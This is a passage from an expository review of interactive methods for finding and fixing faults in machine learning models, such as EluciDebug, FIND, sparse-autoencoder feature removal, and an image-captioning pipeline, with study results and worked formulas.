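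SPATIAL and the DFKI debugger could complement each other. A metric can show that the hiring model shortlists far fewer women, which a graph can't, and the graph can then suggest what to do about it. But a dashboard can miss problems too, because someone has to choose what it measures.

### Users who lack the expertise

The DFKI design gives the user two jobs that need different knowledge. Knowing the company and its applicants helps the user judge a repair to the hiring model, and the user probably has this knowledge. To validate a triplet from a new regulation, the user has to know whether it matches the regulation and whether its technical claim is true. Small companies lack this expertise, and the tool is meant to provide it.

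Specialists could do the validation instead and maintain one graph for many companies. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes tools that would suit this arrangement. Their knowledge graph contains several well-known risk taxonomies and links risks to detectors and recommended actions. Organisations can add their own risks without building the rest.

There is some evidence that a tool can help non-experts notice more risks. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) studied people who build AI applications by writing prompts. In early interviews, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms. The Farsight tool shows prompt writers news reports of related incidents, along with possible uses, affected groups and harms that a language model generates.

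In the main study, 42 people listed possible harms of an email summariser on their own, used one of three aids on a different task, and then listed harms of an article summariser, again on their own. The 14 who used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms the second time. Those who used a simpler version of the tool named 3.00 more, while a written guide made almost no difference (0.14 fewer). People who used either version of the tool seem to have learned something they could apply without it.

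It is less clear whether they learned to spot the important harms. The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change, and the raters barely agreed on either. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Farsight also doesn't help with mitigations, although some participants thought of their own.

RiskRAG does suggest mitigations. In a first study, 50 developers read its report and an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred the report. They rated the clarity of its mitigation strategies at 4.08 out of 5, against 3.08 for the model card. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models and explained their choice. Developers and designers gave better explanations with RiskRAG, but the improvement for media professionals wasn't statistically significant. The participants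 wrote about mitigations but didn't apply any, so the study didn't test whether the suggestions work.

AI may help least with systems that take the most expertise to assess. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI tool and some without. For a chatbot companion, teams with the tool listed more benefits, risks and mitigations, and raters judged them better on most measures. For a system that allocates donor kidneys, teams with the tool listed 59 mitigations and teams without it listed 29. Raters considered the AI-assisted mitigations slightly more effective, but most other ratings didn't improve. One participant said that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. The later section on coding agents covers careless approval in more detail.

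Legal questions can be hard even for specialists. In the TERE4AI study, the five AI ethics experts disagreed about how the AI Act applies to a system that marks out organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics. Three considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited, and one couldn't tell. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to three general assistants and five specialised ones, and found that the specialised ones didn't necessarily give better answers.

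### Deciding when to stop

The user also decides when the system is compliant enough. Sandulu and colleagues don't defend this rule separately, but it fits their other arguments. It leaves trade-offs to someone who knows the business, and they want a quick, affordable tool that doesn't tie companies to a fixed development process.

However, they say themselves that organisations mainly want to deploy quickly and cheaply, which is a reason to stop debugging early. The same user describes the system, validates new knowledge, approves the repairs and ends the process, so one misunderstanding can pass through all four steps without anyone else seeing it. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers will also have to put high-risk systems through a conformity assessment before selling them, regardless of the user's decision.

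Users' confidence is a poor guide to when they should stop, because a risk tool can raise or lower it without any change to the system. In the chatbot workshops, people who had used the AI tool were more confident in their ability to assess risks (3.80 out of 5, against 3.03) and more comfortable recommending the chatbot (2.74 against 1.97), though the chatbot was the same. In the second RiskRAG study, developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading about risks, whether in a RiskRAG report or a model card.

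A better rule would be to stop debugging when the model meets a measured target. The hiring company could decide in advance how large a gap it will accept between the percentages of equally qualified men and women that the model shortlists. Someone other than the user could then measure the gap after each repair. Independent recruiters would also need to judge who was qualified, because the managers' old decisions may be unfair.

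## EluciDebug: users correct a text classifier through its explanations

EluciDebug is a research prototype that looks like an email program. It uses a classifier, a model that sorts messages into folders, and shows which words the classifier relies on. The user corrects the classifier by changing those words. The classifier updates immediately after each change, with no separate approval step, whereas the DFKI debugger would propose repairs for the user to approve.

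In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) first proposed that software should explain its decisions to users, and users should explain back what is wrong with them. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) worked out the principles, built EluciDebug and tested it. Their example is an engineer, Alice, who wants messages from her colleague Bob to go into her "sports" folder if they mention hockey and her "project" folder if they are about work. She could sort Bob's messages by hand until the software learns the difference, but that might take longer than the hockey season lasts. Telling the software which words matter would be quicker.

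### Seven principles

Three of the principles are about the explanation:

- Be sound: everything in the explanation is true of the model.
- Be complete: the explanation leaves out nothing important.
- Don't overwhelm: people can still take it in.

The other four are about the correction:

- Be actionable: people can make corrections through the explanation itself.
- Be reversible: people can undo any change.
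- Always honour feedback: the software never appears to ignore a correction.
- Show incremental changes: people see what each correction did, even if the effect is small.

The first three are hard to satisfy together. An explanation that presents a neural network as a decision tree (a series of simple questions) describes a different model, and one that shows only the ten most important of 10,000 words leaves out most of what the model uses. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a simple model. EluciDebug's classifier starts with the ten words that best separate the two folders in its training messages, and the user can see all of them.

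EluciDebug has two main explanations. The "Why" panel is a local explanation that shows how the words in one message and the sizes of the folders led to a prediction. The "Important words" panel is a global explanation that lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add words, remove them or drag the bars up and down. They can't edit the "Why" panel, so their corrections apply to the model's general rules rather than to its explanation of a single prediction.

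Reversibility matters because users can make a model worse. In the 2010 study, 74 people corrected an earlier prototype that labelled segments of research transcripts. In three of its four versions, users' explanations made no significant difference to accuracy compared with learning only from the labels they had changed. In the fourth, which showed the software's confidence in its predictions and how often it used each label, the explanations improved the accuracy score by 18% on average, but individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better.

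EluciDebug therefore lets users undo any number of steps. Users must notice a problem before they can undo it, so the software also marks every prediction that a correction has changed. The change may not be an improvement, though, and users have no separate set of labelled messages to retest the classifier properly.

### How dragging a bar changes the classifier

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier. To score a folder, it multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by the probability, in that folder, of each word in the new message. It estimates the probability of word n in folder c as:

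Pr(wₙ | c) = (pₙc + Fₙc) / (Σ pₓc + Σ Fₓc)

Fₙc is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and the sums cover all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing term, pₙc, adds imaginary occurrences of the word, usually one. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce the folder's score to zero.

When a user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug raises that word's smoothing term. Suppose "captain" has appeared 3 times in the hockey folder, its smoothing term is 1, and the denominator is 100. Its probability is (1 + 3) / 100, or 0.04. If the user raises the smoothing term to 11, the numerator and denominator both increase by 10, so the probability becomes 14/110, or about 0.13.

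Suppose the probability of "captain" in the baseball folder is also 0.04. The word favoured neither sport before the correction, but each occurrence now favours hockey by about 3.2 to 1. If the folders are the same size and "captain" is the only word in a message that is in the classifier's vocabulary, the probability that the message is about hockey rises from 50% to 76%. Every other word becomes slightly weaker evidence for hockey, because the bottom of its fraction has also grown to 110.

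Without an adjustment, this correction would weaken as the user labelled more messages. Suppose the classifier uses ten words and new labels double all the real counts. "Captain" now has 6 real occurrences, and its probability would fall to 17/200, or 0.085. To preserve the correction, EluciDebug raises the smoothing terms in proportion to the real counts. The smoothing term for "captain" becomes 22, and the probability stays at 28/220, or about 0.13.

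### What the experiment found

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make a classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. The classifier sorted 20Newsgroups messages into hockey and baseball. It started with five labelled messages on each sport, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled.

Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The experiment therefore tested explanations and word corrections together, and can't show how much each contributed.

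The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of messages put in a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier puts there).

| Average result | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | 0 |
| F1 at the end | 0.85 | 0.77 |
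| F1 improvement per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 after retraining on all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The claim that corrections were "up to twice as efficient" comes from the fourth row, which measures efficiency per action rather than per minute, and labelling a message is quick. Early actions also tend to help most, so the measure favours the group that took fewer actions. But when the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group was never ahead.

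The result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words in the messages each person had labelled. This retraining used the labels but not the word corrections, so the group with almost four times as many labels did better. With the same labels, that group's classifiers had an F1 of 0.77 using ten words and 0.94 using all of them. For these participants, the short word list that made the classifier easy to explain lowered F1 by 0.17, about twice the EluciDebug group's 0.08 advantage.

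Kulesza and colleagues conclude that word corrections are most useful when labelled examples are scarce, and that combining corrections with labelling may be best when labelling is quick. But the word tools may have discouraged people from labelling. Three EluciDebug users labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

The figure of 52% better understanding comes from a written test. Participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis, supposedly the only ones the software had learned from, and explained how it would sort 12 new ones. A researcher graded their reasons without knowing which group they were in. Most of the difference came from words that appeared in the training messages but had no obvious link to the topic. EluciDebug users scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the other group scored 2.8. The groups did about equally well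 on obvious words. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size, even though the "Why" panel displayed it.

The test also favoured the EluciDebug group, whose members could look at an "Important words" chart while they answered. Some of the 52% may therefore reflect their ability to read the chart, a useful skill, rather than their memory of how the classifier works.

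EluciDebug users rated their software as more helpful than the other group rated theirs (4.8 out of 6, against 4.3), and they didn't report a heavier workload.

### When choosing words doesn't help

Later experiments also suggest that word feedback helps most when a model has had little training. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used the same hockey and baseball task. For a classifier trained on 16 emails, word feedback raised accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2%, a little above the 83.6% reached with labels. For a classifier trained on 200 emails, word feedback raised accuracy only from 94.4% to 95.8%.

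In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For each of 56 words, participants saw how removing it would change the model's score on 100 reviews, then decided whether to keep it. On 2,500 other reviews, the resulting models were no better on average than the originals.

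This doesn't contradict the EluciDebug result, because the film model started with 400 labelled reviews and about 6,460 words and phrases. Participants could only remove words, so they had less to contribute. But the study does show that instant feedback may lead people to choose words that suit the reviews on the screen rather than reviews in general.

People can also remove a useful word because it looks wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang point out in *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification* that "problems" can predict a positive opinion in product reviews. It might appear in sentences such as "I've had no problems". A user who sees it on a list of positive words would probably delete it.

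### Trust and frustration

Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who could not correct what they saw. Smith-Renner and colleagues tested this with 180 crowdworkers on the weaker classifier and another 180 on the stronger one. Each person reviewed 20 emails, with or without the three most influential words highlighted. Some gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the predictions, and some chose the words that should matter.

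With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration and the chance to give feedback reduced it. Of the people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, 73% said they would be frustrated to use the model, compared with about a quarter of those who gave feedback without seeing explanations. The two effects were largely independent, and the researchers found no significant evidence that explanations increased frustration more for people who couldn't give feedback. Explanations were frustrating mainly because they showed people that the model was bad.

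With the stronger classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But among people who saw no explanation, those who had to suggest words trusted the model less than those who gave no feedback.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found a more general loss of trust. The researchers showed 153 crowdworkers 90 photos in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone judged whether the boxes were right, and some people also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this second group that the software would learn from their corrections, though it never did. People who made corrections trusted the software less and thought it less accurate than people who only judged the boxes, even when the researchers had arranged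 for its accuracy to rise from 70% to 90%. One possible reason is that people remember mistakes better when they have to fix them.

The same researchers studied the question again in 2026, with less clear results. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which reused some of the 2020 data, reports three experiments. In the first, people who corrected boxes had a worse impression of how the software changed over time, but their trust was not significantly lower. In the other two, which were closer to EluciDebug, participants saw the five words that had most influenced a naive Bayes classifier, and some edited the list. Editing had no significant effect on trust in either experiment.

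The researchers suggest that the type of feedback explains the difference. Correcting a box feels like cleaning up after the software, because whether a photo contains a face is a matter of fact. Editing the list of the five most important words feels more like teaching the software, since the choice is partly a matter of opinion. They acknowledge that they didn't test this directly, and the text task also included explanations that the photo task lacked.

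This evidence favors letting people correct the reasons for a prediction over having them fix one obvious mistake after another. It also favors explaining a weak model only if people can respond to the explanation. EluciDebug does both, and its users also saw their corrections take effect, unlike users in the face and email studies. But its researchers asked users about helpfulness and workload, not trust, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have held up.

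Higher trust can also be misplaced. In both 2026 text experiments, people thought the classifier was getting more accurate when it wasn't, whether or not they had given feedback.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to large neural networks

Naive Bayes treats each word separately, so "captain" has one probability for each folder. The bar on the screen shows that probability, and users can change it by dragging the bar.

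A large neural network has no such number. It combines words over many layers, so the effect of a word depends on the words around it, and each weight helps to process many words. LIME can estimate how much "captain" contributed to one prediction, but that estimate isn't stored anywhere in the network. If a user changed it from 0.04 to 0.13, the software would have to work out which weights to change, and by how much, without making the network's other predictions worse.

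Honeycutt and colleagues note that adjusting weights directly requires either a simple model or a strong understanding of a complex one. The alternative is to turn the user's correction into something the model can learn from, such as new training examples that reflect it. But retraining takes time and may not have exactly the effect the user wanted, so it is harder to honour feedback and show the result of each small change. Kulesza and colleagues left open which other models would suit their approach.

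A current language model could probably sort hockey from baseball messages without any training examples, and Alice could write her rule about Bob's messages as an instruction. Unlike with naive Bayes, though, she couldn't calculate the instruction's effect in advance. FIND lets people debug a neural network by switching off whole features instead of adjusting single words.

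## FIND: people switch off faulty features in a neural network

A neural network has no separate number for each word, so people can't correct it the way EluciDebug's users do. Instead, it computes internal features that each respond to certain patterns in a text. In *FIND* (short for Feature Investigation and Disabling), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) proposed that people look at what each feature responds to and switch off the ones that shouldn't affect the prediction. The paper is one of the 15 studies in the 2021 survey.

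### How the method works

FIND treats a classifier as two parts. The first, feature extraction, turns a text into a list of numbers. The networks in the main experiments had 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each filter scans the text and keeps only its strongest response, which gives 30 features. The second, classification, weighs the features for and against each class and turns the totals into probabilities.

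Debugging then takes five steps:

1. Trace: for each feature and each training text, software works backwards to the words that produced the feature's value. In these networks, that is the one phrase to which the filter responded most strongly.
2. Display: the software draws a word cloud for each feature, with the strongest phrases in the largest type. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his".
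3. Ask: ten crowdworkers say which class the word cloud fits, or that it could be either.
4. Disable: the software compares the majority answer with the class that the feature supports in the network. If they differ, it switches the feature off.
5. Retrain: the software leaves the first part alone and trains the last layer again on the original data.

The question doesn't mention how the network uses the feature, so the crowdworkers can't simply agree with the network.

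With some features switched off, the classifier computes its probabilities as:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of features, W holds the weight of each feature for each class, and b is a constant for each class. Q is a table of the same shape as W, filled with 1s at the start, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The software disables a feature by setting its column in Q to 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

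Suppose there are two features and two classes, with f = (1, 2). W is the identity matrix, so the first feature supports only the first class and the second feature only the second, and b is 0. The scores are 1 and 2, and the second class gets a probability of e² / (e¹ + e²), or 0.73. Suppose the second feature responds to people's names, and the crowdworkers reject it. The scores become 1 and 0, and the first class gets e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), which is also 0.73, so the prediction changes from the second class to the first before retraining adjusts W and b.

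### Whether crowdworkers can tell good features from bad

The first experiment tested whether people's opinions of the word clouds matched the features' real value. The researchers used very little training data so that some features would be poor. They used 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, which the network had to sort into positive and negative, and 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories. They ranked each network's 30 features by the crowdworkers' answers, switched off ten or twenty at a time, and measured the macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across classes). Each figure is an average over three networks.

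| Features switched off | Macro F1, Yelp | Macro F1, Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Top and middle ten | 0.599 | 0.556 |

In both tasks, the higher the crowd ranked a group of features, the more the network's performance dropped when that group was removed. But removing the ten lowest-ranked features helped only on Yelp, and that gain of 0.011 is small compared with the differences between the three networks. On the Amazon reviews, even the lowest-ranked features were slightly useful.

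When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, the Yelp results no longer followed the crowd's ranking. Switching off the top ten features left the macro F1 almost unchanged (0.798, against 0.799), while switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. They suspect that the word clouds the crowd ranked the features from didn't accurately show what these features responded to.

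### Gender bias

In the second experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies. Most surgeons in such data are men and most nurses are women, so a classifier tends to use gender as a clue and mislabel female surgeons and male nurses.

They measured the bias with two sums. The false positive equality difference (FPED) is:

FPED = |FPR − FPR(men)| + |FPR − FPR(women)|

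FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of surgeons that the network labels as nurses. If that share is 10% overall, 4% for men and 25% for women, the FPED is 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum for nurses labelled as surgeons. Both are 0 when the network makes each kind of mistake equally often for men and women.

A second task was to detect abusive posts. Its training data was biased against women, so classifiers often labelled harmless posts about them as abusive. In both tasks, crowdworkers had instructions not to treat gender terms as a sign of either class.

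| Task and repair | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: no repair | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse: crowd's choice | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse: stricter rule | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts: no repair | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive posts: crowd's choice | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive posts: stricter rule | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

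The crowd's choices reduced the bias in the first task but increased it in the second. Many features responded to phrases that combined gender with real evidence, such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". Most crowdworkers correctly judged the surgical and nursing phrases relevant to the occupations, so those features stayed on.

The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gender term, whatever else they contained. This stricter rule lowered both measures in both tasks, but for abusive posts it switched off 18 of the 30 features on average and reduced macro F1 by 0.04. On a different collection of posts, the abuse classifiers' FPED stayed about the same.

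The stricter rule only works for someone who already knows that the problem is gender. The retest also has to measure the fault that the repair was meant to fix. For abusive posts, a team that checked only the macro F1 after the crowd's repair would have seen a drop of 0.013, and might have accepted the repair without noticing that the bias had grown.

### Names and product types

The third experiment tested classifiers on material unlike their training data. The first task used posts about Christianity and atheism from 20Newsgroups. Many of the word clouds for atheism were full of names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, because certain people had posted a lot in that group. The researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features based on crowdworkers' answers. After that, the macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other 20Newsgroups posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the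 same two subjects, where the names were no help.

The second task was to sort product reviews into positive and negative. The researchers trained the networks on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and disabled six features on average. Macro F1 rose only from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products. One of the disabled features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive clothing reviews ("my 3 year old son loves this").

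The names were an easier bug to fix because "Keith" is obviously no reason to classify a post as atheist, and because the networks relied on names so heavily that removing them made a real difference. Most features in the clothing networks were already relevant to the task, so there was less to gain from switching any off. The gender features were harder to judge because one word cloud could contain both a good reason and a bad one, and people could only keep or reject the whole feature.

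In the bias and product experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the repaired networks only with unrepaired ones, so the results can't show whether software could have chosen the features as well as the crowd did. The method also takes a lot of human effort. At ten answers per feature, a network with 30 features needs 300 answers. BERT, a language model from 2018, has 768 features at the equivalent point and would need 7,680.

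### Smaller features in a language model

One solution to mixed features is to split them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the internal activity of a language model as a sum of simpler parts:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here x is the list of numbers at one point in the language model, each v is a feature the autoencoder has learned, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than numbers in x, but nearly all the f values are 0 for any given word. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise. The error term is what the autoencoder fails to capture, which is 1–15% of the variation in this case. A person who inspects only the features won't see a bug in the error term.

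The researchers set up an extreme version of the surgeon and nurse problem. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Software estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers, and this narrowed the list to 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched them off. They call this method SHIFT.

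They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer uses gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
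| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by software that had gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Unlike FIND, this experiment compares features chosen by people with features chosen by software. In the fourth row, software used labelled, balanced data to find the features that contributed most to predicting gender. The human judges had no such labels, but their choices gave the same overall accuracy and higher accuracy for the worst group. After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data.

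However, the researchers themselves judged the features, and they had built the gender bias into the training data. Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even if people don't know in advance what the unwanted signal is. They judged whether each feature was relevant to profession, which doesn't require that knowledge, but people who know what is wrong will probably recognise it sooner. The result also comes from one task and one model, which is tiny by today's standards.

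### Language models as judges

A person can judge 67 features by hand, but large models have far more. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was given five texts that activated a feature and the five words the feature promoted most, and it scored how closely the feature related to gender and to profession. The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the instructions until the model's scores agreed better with their labels. Even then, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss real connections.

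Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version that needs no judge, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses that version. Software trains a small classifier to predict the unwanted signal, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to it. People and a language model only checked that the chosen features made sense. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves:

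score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

By this formula, the human judgements in the professor and nurse experiment score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. But the version without a judge needs labels for the unwanted signal, so somebody has to identify the bug first.

The score is a poor guide to which autoencoder is best. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders at the usual setting, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, when the test removed many features at once, scores were lower for autoencoders that had learned those features better. This doesn't undermine the accuracy gains in the 2024 experiment, which the researchers measured directly. But developers still have no reliable way to choose the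 autoencoder whose features they will judge.

Two papers from 2026 compare language models with human judges on similar tasks, though neither is about debugging. In *Less is Enough*, GPT-4o-mini chose features that were relevant to a task, and two annotators confirmed 84–86% of a sample of its choices. They didn't look at the features it had rejected, so it isn't clear how many relevant ones it missed. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and a panel of three psychologists judged the same 723 candidate features. The psychologists accepted 138, and the model accepted 103 of those. But the model accepted 286 features, so the psychologists had rejected nearly two-thirds of its choices. A debugger that switched off features with this error rate would remove many useful ones, though stronger models may do better. In the researchers' final procedure, a psychologist checks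 the model's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three.

Another approach keeps the human judge but shortens the list of features to check. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by how often the classifier is wrong when they are active. A user can narrow down the 6,144 features in the paper's example by asking, for instance, which are most common in science articles that the classifier mistook for business news. Five PhD students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful. But it showed only short extracts, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. The study didn't include any repairs.

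### Bugs that nobody suspects

The main objection to all these methods is that an explanation may not reveal a bug to someone who isn't already looking for it. Ordinary testing often misses the bug too, because the test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

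Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image classifiers. They planted one of three false clues in the training images for one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the clue to images it had placed in other classes made it switch to the clue's class more than 85% of the time.

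They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Some participants learned beforehand that there might be spurious signals, and the others didn't. They saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. SmoothGrad highlights the parts of an image that mattered most, TCAV scores how much a named concept matters, and influence functions show the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

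| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty model 3, one point below the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and that rating wouldn't stop a faulty model from going into use. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below 3, and TCAV works only if someone has named the suspicious concept in advance.

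In separate tests on X-rays and dog photos, explanations that highlight parts of an image often marked a tag even when the classifier ignored it, which would lead a developer to look for a bug that doesn't exist. They were also poor at revealing when a classifier relied on a blurred background.

FIND avoids part of this problem. Someone who looks at highlighted images one at a time may never see one with the tag. FIND's word clouds draw on all the training texts, so a false clue that strongly activates a feature should appear in that feature's cloud, though the person still has to recognise it. In the atheism task, crowdworkers rejected names even though they were asked only which class a word cloud fitted, which suggests that people can catch a bug they don't suspect if it is obvious enough. But crowdworkers kept features that mixed gender with occupation even after the instructions had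 mentioned gender. Neither FIND nor SHIFT has shown that people can find a subtle bug they don't suspect.

Some later papers dispute how far the objection goes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation by how well they do this. A good score wouldn't show that a person would notice the correlation.

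Other researchers use software to look for the bug. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that detects and names spurious correlations from a model's weights. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent forms a hypothesis about what an image model relies on, runs experiments to test it, and starts again if the results don't fit the hypothesis. In tests on 130 models with built-in dependencies, the agent did better when it could review its own findings.

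*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole repair for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes suspicious patterns, each with a short piece of code that detects it. Software keeps the patterns that predict a label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. A shift in the classifier's prediction shows that it was relying on the pattern, and is stronger evidence than a highlighted word. Finally, the software retrains the classifier on data in which the pattern no longer predicts the label.

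On a dataset of online comments, this raised BERT's accuracy at detecting toxicity from 59.0% to 71.8% for the worst-performing group. An earlier method had reached 70.1%, but it needed people to label the groups. UNMASK also found well-known faults in classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. This is weaker evidence that it can find new faults, because the language model's training data may have described the known ones.

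It can only find patterns that a line of code can check, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. In the online comments, its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled, missing "male" and "female".

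## An image-captioning system: people simulate repairs before they are built

EluciDebug and FIND each correct a single model. Many AI systems are pipelines in which each model works on the output of the one before. When a pipeline gives bad results, its developers have to decide which component to improve, and they may spend a lot of effort on the wrong one. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) proposed having people correct one component's output by hand, so that developers can see how much the final result improves before building a fix.

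The researchers tested this on an image-captioning system, in a paper first posted in 2016. The system is out of date because current AI models can caption an image in a single step, but people who build pipelines from language models still have to decide which component to repair.

### Three components and three difficulties

The captioning system works in this order:

1. The word detector takes the image and lists words that probably apply to it, each with a score. Its vocabulary is the 1,000 most common words in the training captions.
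2. The language model turns these words into the 500 likeliest captions. It is a simple statistical model and has no access to the image.
3. The reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best match.

Nushi and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to trace a bad caption to one component. One is that quality is a matter of degree. A word list or a caption is often partly right, so no component simply passes or fails.

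The components are also entangled, meaning the quality of one depends on the others. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture, and all three components contributed to the error. The detector listed "blender" with a low score (0.57), the language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

Repairing one component can make the whole system worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". When the researchers corrected the list to include only the prominent words, the caption got worse because the language model rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. The same thing can happen when developers have tuned a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, because the tuning no longer fits once those mistakes are gone.

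### How people simulate a repair

The method has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers rate the system's final output.
2. Crowdworkers correct the output of one component by hand.
3. The software replaces the original output with the corrected one and runs the rest of the system.
4. Crowdworkers rate the new final output.

To test repairs to several components together, the researchers repeat steps 2 and 3 for each component in order. That way, people correct the output that a later component produces after the earlier repairs.

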